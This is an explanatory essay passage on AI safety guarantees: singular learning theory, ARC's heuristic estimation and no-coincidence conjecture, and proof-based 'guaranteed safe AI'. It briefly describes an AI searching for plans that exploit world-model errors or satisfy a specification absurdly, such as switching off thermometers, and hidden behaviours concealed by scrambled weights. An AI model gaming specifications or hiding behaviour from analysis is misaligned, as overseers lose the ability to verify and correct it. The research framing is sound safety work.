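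Fₙ = −ln ∫ e^(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

A low free energy means that the learner as a whole gave the data a high probability. Watanabe proved that, as n grows,

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded random term

where w₀ has the lowest possible true loss. The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the supply of good weights runs out as the standard rises. The share of weights whose true loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ, and the whole number m adds a logarithmic correction.

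For example, let two weights a and b range from −1 to 1. If the excess loss is a² + b², only one point is perfect, and 0.008% of the square has an excess loss below 0.0001. If the excess loss is (ab)², every point on either axis is perfect, and 5.6% of the square is below that threshold. The learning coefficient λ is 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. A model with d parameters and a single, well-defined best setting has λ = d/2, but neural networks have many equivalent settings, so λ can be much smaller. When the model can represent the truth, the Bayesian learner's average excess loss on new data is about λ/n, so it depends on λ rather than on the parameter count.

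The formula also predicts sudden changes as data accumulate. Suppose one region of weights has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 5, and another has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 50. If we ignore the smaller terms, the simpler region has the lower free energy until 0.01n exceeds 45 ln n, at about 49,000 examples, after which the learner switches to the more accurate region.

The theorem assumes i.i.d. data, a smooth enough loss, and a fixed network as the amount of data grows without limit. It doesn't give the number of examples needed for a good approximation. Gradient descent also ends at a single setting of the weights, which depends on the starting point and step size, and no theorem shows that it favors the same regions as a Bayesian learner would.

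Researchers try to close this gap by estimating λ near the trained weights. In 2023, Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed running a noisy form of gradient descent around those weights and recording how far the loss rises on average. Their estimates agreed with the exact values for linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, but no exact values are available for transformers. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues have used such estimates to divide the training of small transformers into stages. This is evidence that λ tracks something real, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the finished model. Simon and colleagues think these researchers share their goal but use different tools.

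### Estimates that can be revised

Whereas a proof has to rule out every pattern that could make its conclusion false, a heuristic argument uses only the patterns that someone has noticed, and its conclusion can change when someone notices another. When nothing is known about how two events are related, the basic step is to estimate the probability of both by multiplying their probabilities, and to revise the estimate if a connection turns up (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*).

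They illustrate it with twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln x)², which adds up to about 6,250 pairs below a million. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to about 12,500. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate to about 9,400. Accounting for divisibility by larger primes lowers it to about 8,250, compared with the true number of 8,169.

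The observation about odd numbers was correct, but it made the estimate worse until the next observation was added. Christiano and colleagues expect any method of this kind to have that flaw. The presumption can also fail completely. It again predicts about 6,250 prime pairs of the form x and x + 1, but one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

A proof checker accepts a proof, accepts a disproof or returns no verdict. Christiano and colleagues want a "heuristic estimator", a program that takes a statement and any set of arguments and always returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have. For example, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

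The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if it never does so in testing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple case. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so observing it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, from about three million samples in total, and multiply them.

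Since 2025, ARC has aimed to match the accuracy of random sampling, for the same amount of computation, with estimates it calls "mechanistic". The term has no formal definition, but the main rule is never to assume that unseen cases resemble those already seen. Suppose a program has 2ⁿ possible inputs, its known structure suggests an average output of 0, and it returns 1 on each of 100 inputs tried. Sampling would estimate the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimator would estimate it at 100/2ⁿ until given an explanation for the pattern.

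### Must there be a reason?

This approach depends on mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) restates the principle in ARC's terms as the claim that, for every mathematical expression, some heuristic argument would give the estimator an adequate explanation of its value.

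The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns a special case into a precise conjecture. It considers a circuit that permutes the set of 3n-bit strings, so different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation, each of the 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros would have about one chance in 2ⁿ of producing such an output, so the coincidence would have a probability of about e^(−2ⁿ), or about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. Some simple circuits, such as one that flips every bit, do have the property, but for an obvious reason.

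The conjecture is that a fast program exists that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which implies that every unsatisfiable logical formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Most complexity theorists doubt that. The 99% version allows the program to wrongly accept some circuits, as long as they are rare. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, with one further assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

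ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of ZFC, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. Researchers could still find a program that works. If the conjecture is false, ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks can be explained in its sense, since a trained network's low loss is also far too unlikely to be an accident.

### Random networks, and then trained ones

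The clearest result so far is a theorem in Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The paper's method estimates a network's average output when its inputs are Gaussian. For one ReLU unit whose input has mean 0 and variance 1, the average is exactly 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, while averaging 10,000 samples leaves a typical error of 0.006. For a whole network, the method summarizes the distribution by its means, covariances and cumulants, and passes this summary from layer to layer. Cumulants measure how far the joint distribution of several units departs from a Gaussian.

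Wu and colleagues proved that their method reaches high accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, for networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. In experiments on ReLU networks 256 units wide, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. With eight layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

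The method was especially good at rare events. With a budget equal to 5,695 samples, its typical error was under 30% for outputs with a probability of about one in 570,000. A sample of that size would almost always miss such outputs.

Trained networks are harder because training gives the weights a structure that the theorem doesn't account for. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, which worked slightly worse than ordinary gradient descent. They suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, but have not worked out how.

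*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an essay by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of such structure and has spent very little time on real data. It also considers an objection from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, no fast analysis could expose a hidden behaviour. ARC's answer is to watch the network during training and record each structure as it forms, which wouldn't help a customer who receives only the finished weights.

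In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director describes two bets the organization is making. The director thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than 50–50 odds that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary, and sees a significant chance that, if the approach fails, this will be clear within 6 to 12 months.

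### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which keeps the demand for proof but changes what has to be proved. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

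Proofs based on a model of the physical world already exist for narrow problems. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues modelled how two aircraft move and proved which instructions to climb or descend keep them apart. They then checked the advice of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system under development, against these instructions and found situations in which it was unsafe. The model needed only a few equations of motion and limits on how hard a pilot can pull up. A similar proof about an AI that gives medical or political advice would need a model of human bodies or societies.

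Critics mainly doubt that such a model can be accurate enough. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs concern symbols and not the world, and that for something like a human body we have neither the complete rules nor the detailed measurements that a simulation would need. If a proof limits the probability of disaster to one in a million in the world model, but the total variation distance between the model's outcomes and the real ones could be as much as 1%, the proof guarantees only that the real probability is at most 1.0001%, nearly all of which comes from the model's error. An AI that searches through many plans for one that passes the check may also favour plans that exploit such errors.

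Defenders reply that a model can be inaccurate as long as it errs on the side of caution. An engineer needs only a value that the road's grip never falls below to prove that a car can stop in time. If the coefficient of friction is at least 0.3, a car travelling at 72 km/h can brake to a halt within 68 metres. The proof covers every such road, wet or dry, but not ice, where the coefficient may be 0.1. If the model includes ice, the car must go no faster than about 42 km/h to stop within the same distance. Caution makes the system less useful, and someone still has to know which dangers to include. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the system in use and switching to a simpler, safer one when observations contradict the model.

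This reply is convincing for cars and power grids, where engineers know the main variables and can put limits on them. It is much weaker for systems that act mainly by talking to people, because nobody can reliably limit what a persuasive text could lead readers to do.

Another objection is that no one can write "harm" as a formula, just as no one has a formula for "shows a dog". Supporters suggest starting with tasks whose dangers engineers already define, such as voltages outside a safe range. Critics also point out that verifiers can't handle networks with a trillion weights, but the programme can avoid this problem by leaving the network unverified. The network proposes a plan with a proof that the plan is safe, and a small, trusted program checks the proof before the plan starts. If the network can't find a proof, the plan doesn't go ahead.

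In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop these ideas. No published guarantee of this kind covers a general-purpose language model.

### What AI-generated proofs change

The supply of proofs was an obvious weakness of Dalrymple and colleagues' plan when they wrote it, but it is much less of one now. AI systems have refuted long-standing hypotheses about computation and turned published convergence proofs into hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean. A proof checker such as Lean makes it safe to accept a proof from an untrusted system, as long as the statement proved is the intended one.

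New proofs can also confirm heuristic estimates. The Alignment Research Center asks what share of the numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Suppose each number scores +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. If the scores behaved like independent coin tosses, their sum would typically be about √(2³⁰) = 32,768, which puts the share within about 0.0015 percentage points of one half. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every exponent above 1/2, the sum over the first N numbers eventually stays below N raised to that exponent. Mathematicians found the coin-toss argument persuasive long before AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026.

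But many of the guarantees would still be missing even with a better prover. Most normally trained image networks are not robust, so there is no robustness to prove. If NP and coNP differ, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness in any proof system.

A prover takes a specification as given, so it can't detect that the specification fails to express what people want. Suppose a hospital specifies that no patient's recorded temperature may exceed 38 °C. A plan to switch off the thermometers meets this specification, and a proof checker such as Lean would accept a proof that it does. AI can help by searching for absurd plans that meet the specification, so that people can tighten the wording. Someone still has to recognise that a plan is absurd, and a search that finds no more absurd plans doesn't show that none are left.

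Anthropic makes a related distinction in its work on automating alignment research. It starts with failures that public benchmarks can measure, and cites a warning by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement lets their errors go unnoticed. The measurable tasks include proving a stated theorem, but not deciding whether the theorem captures what a hospital means by "safe".

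Assumptions about data need a different kind of evidence. Whether next year's patients will resemble this year's depends on the patients, the scanners and the doctors who refer them. An AI could help by monitoring incoming scans, or by proving a theorem that needs a weaker assumption. But unlabelled scans may not reveal a change in the correct diagnoses, so the hospital still has to label some new scans.
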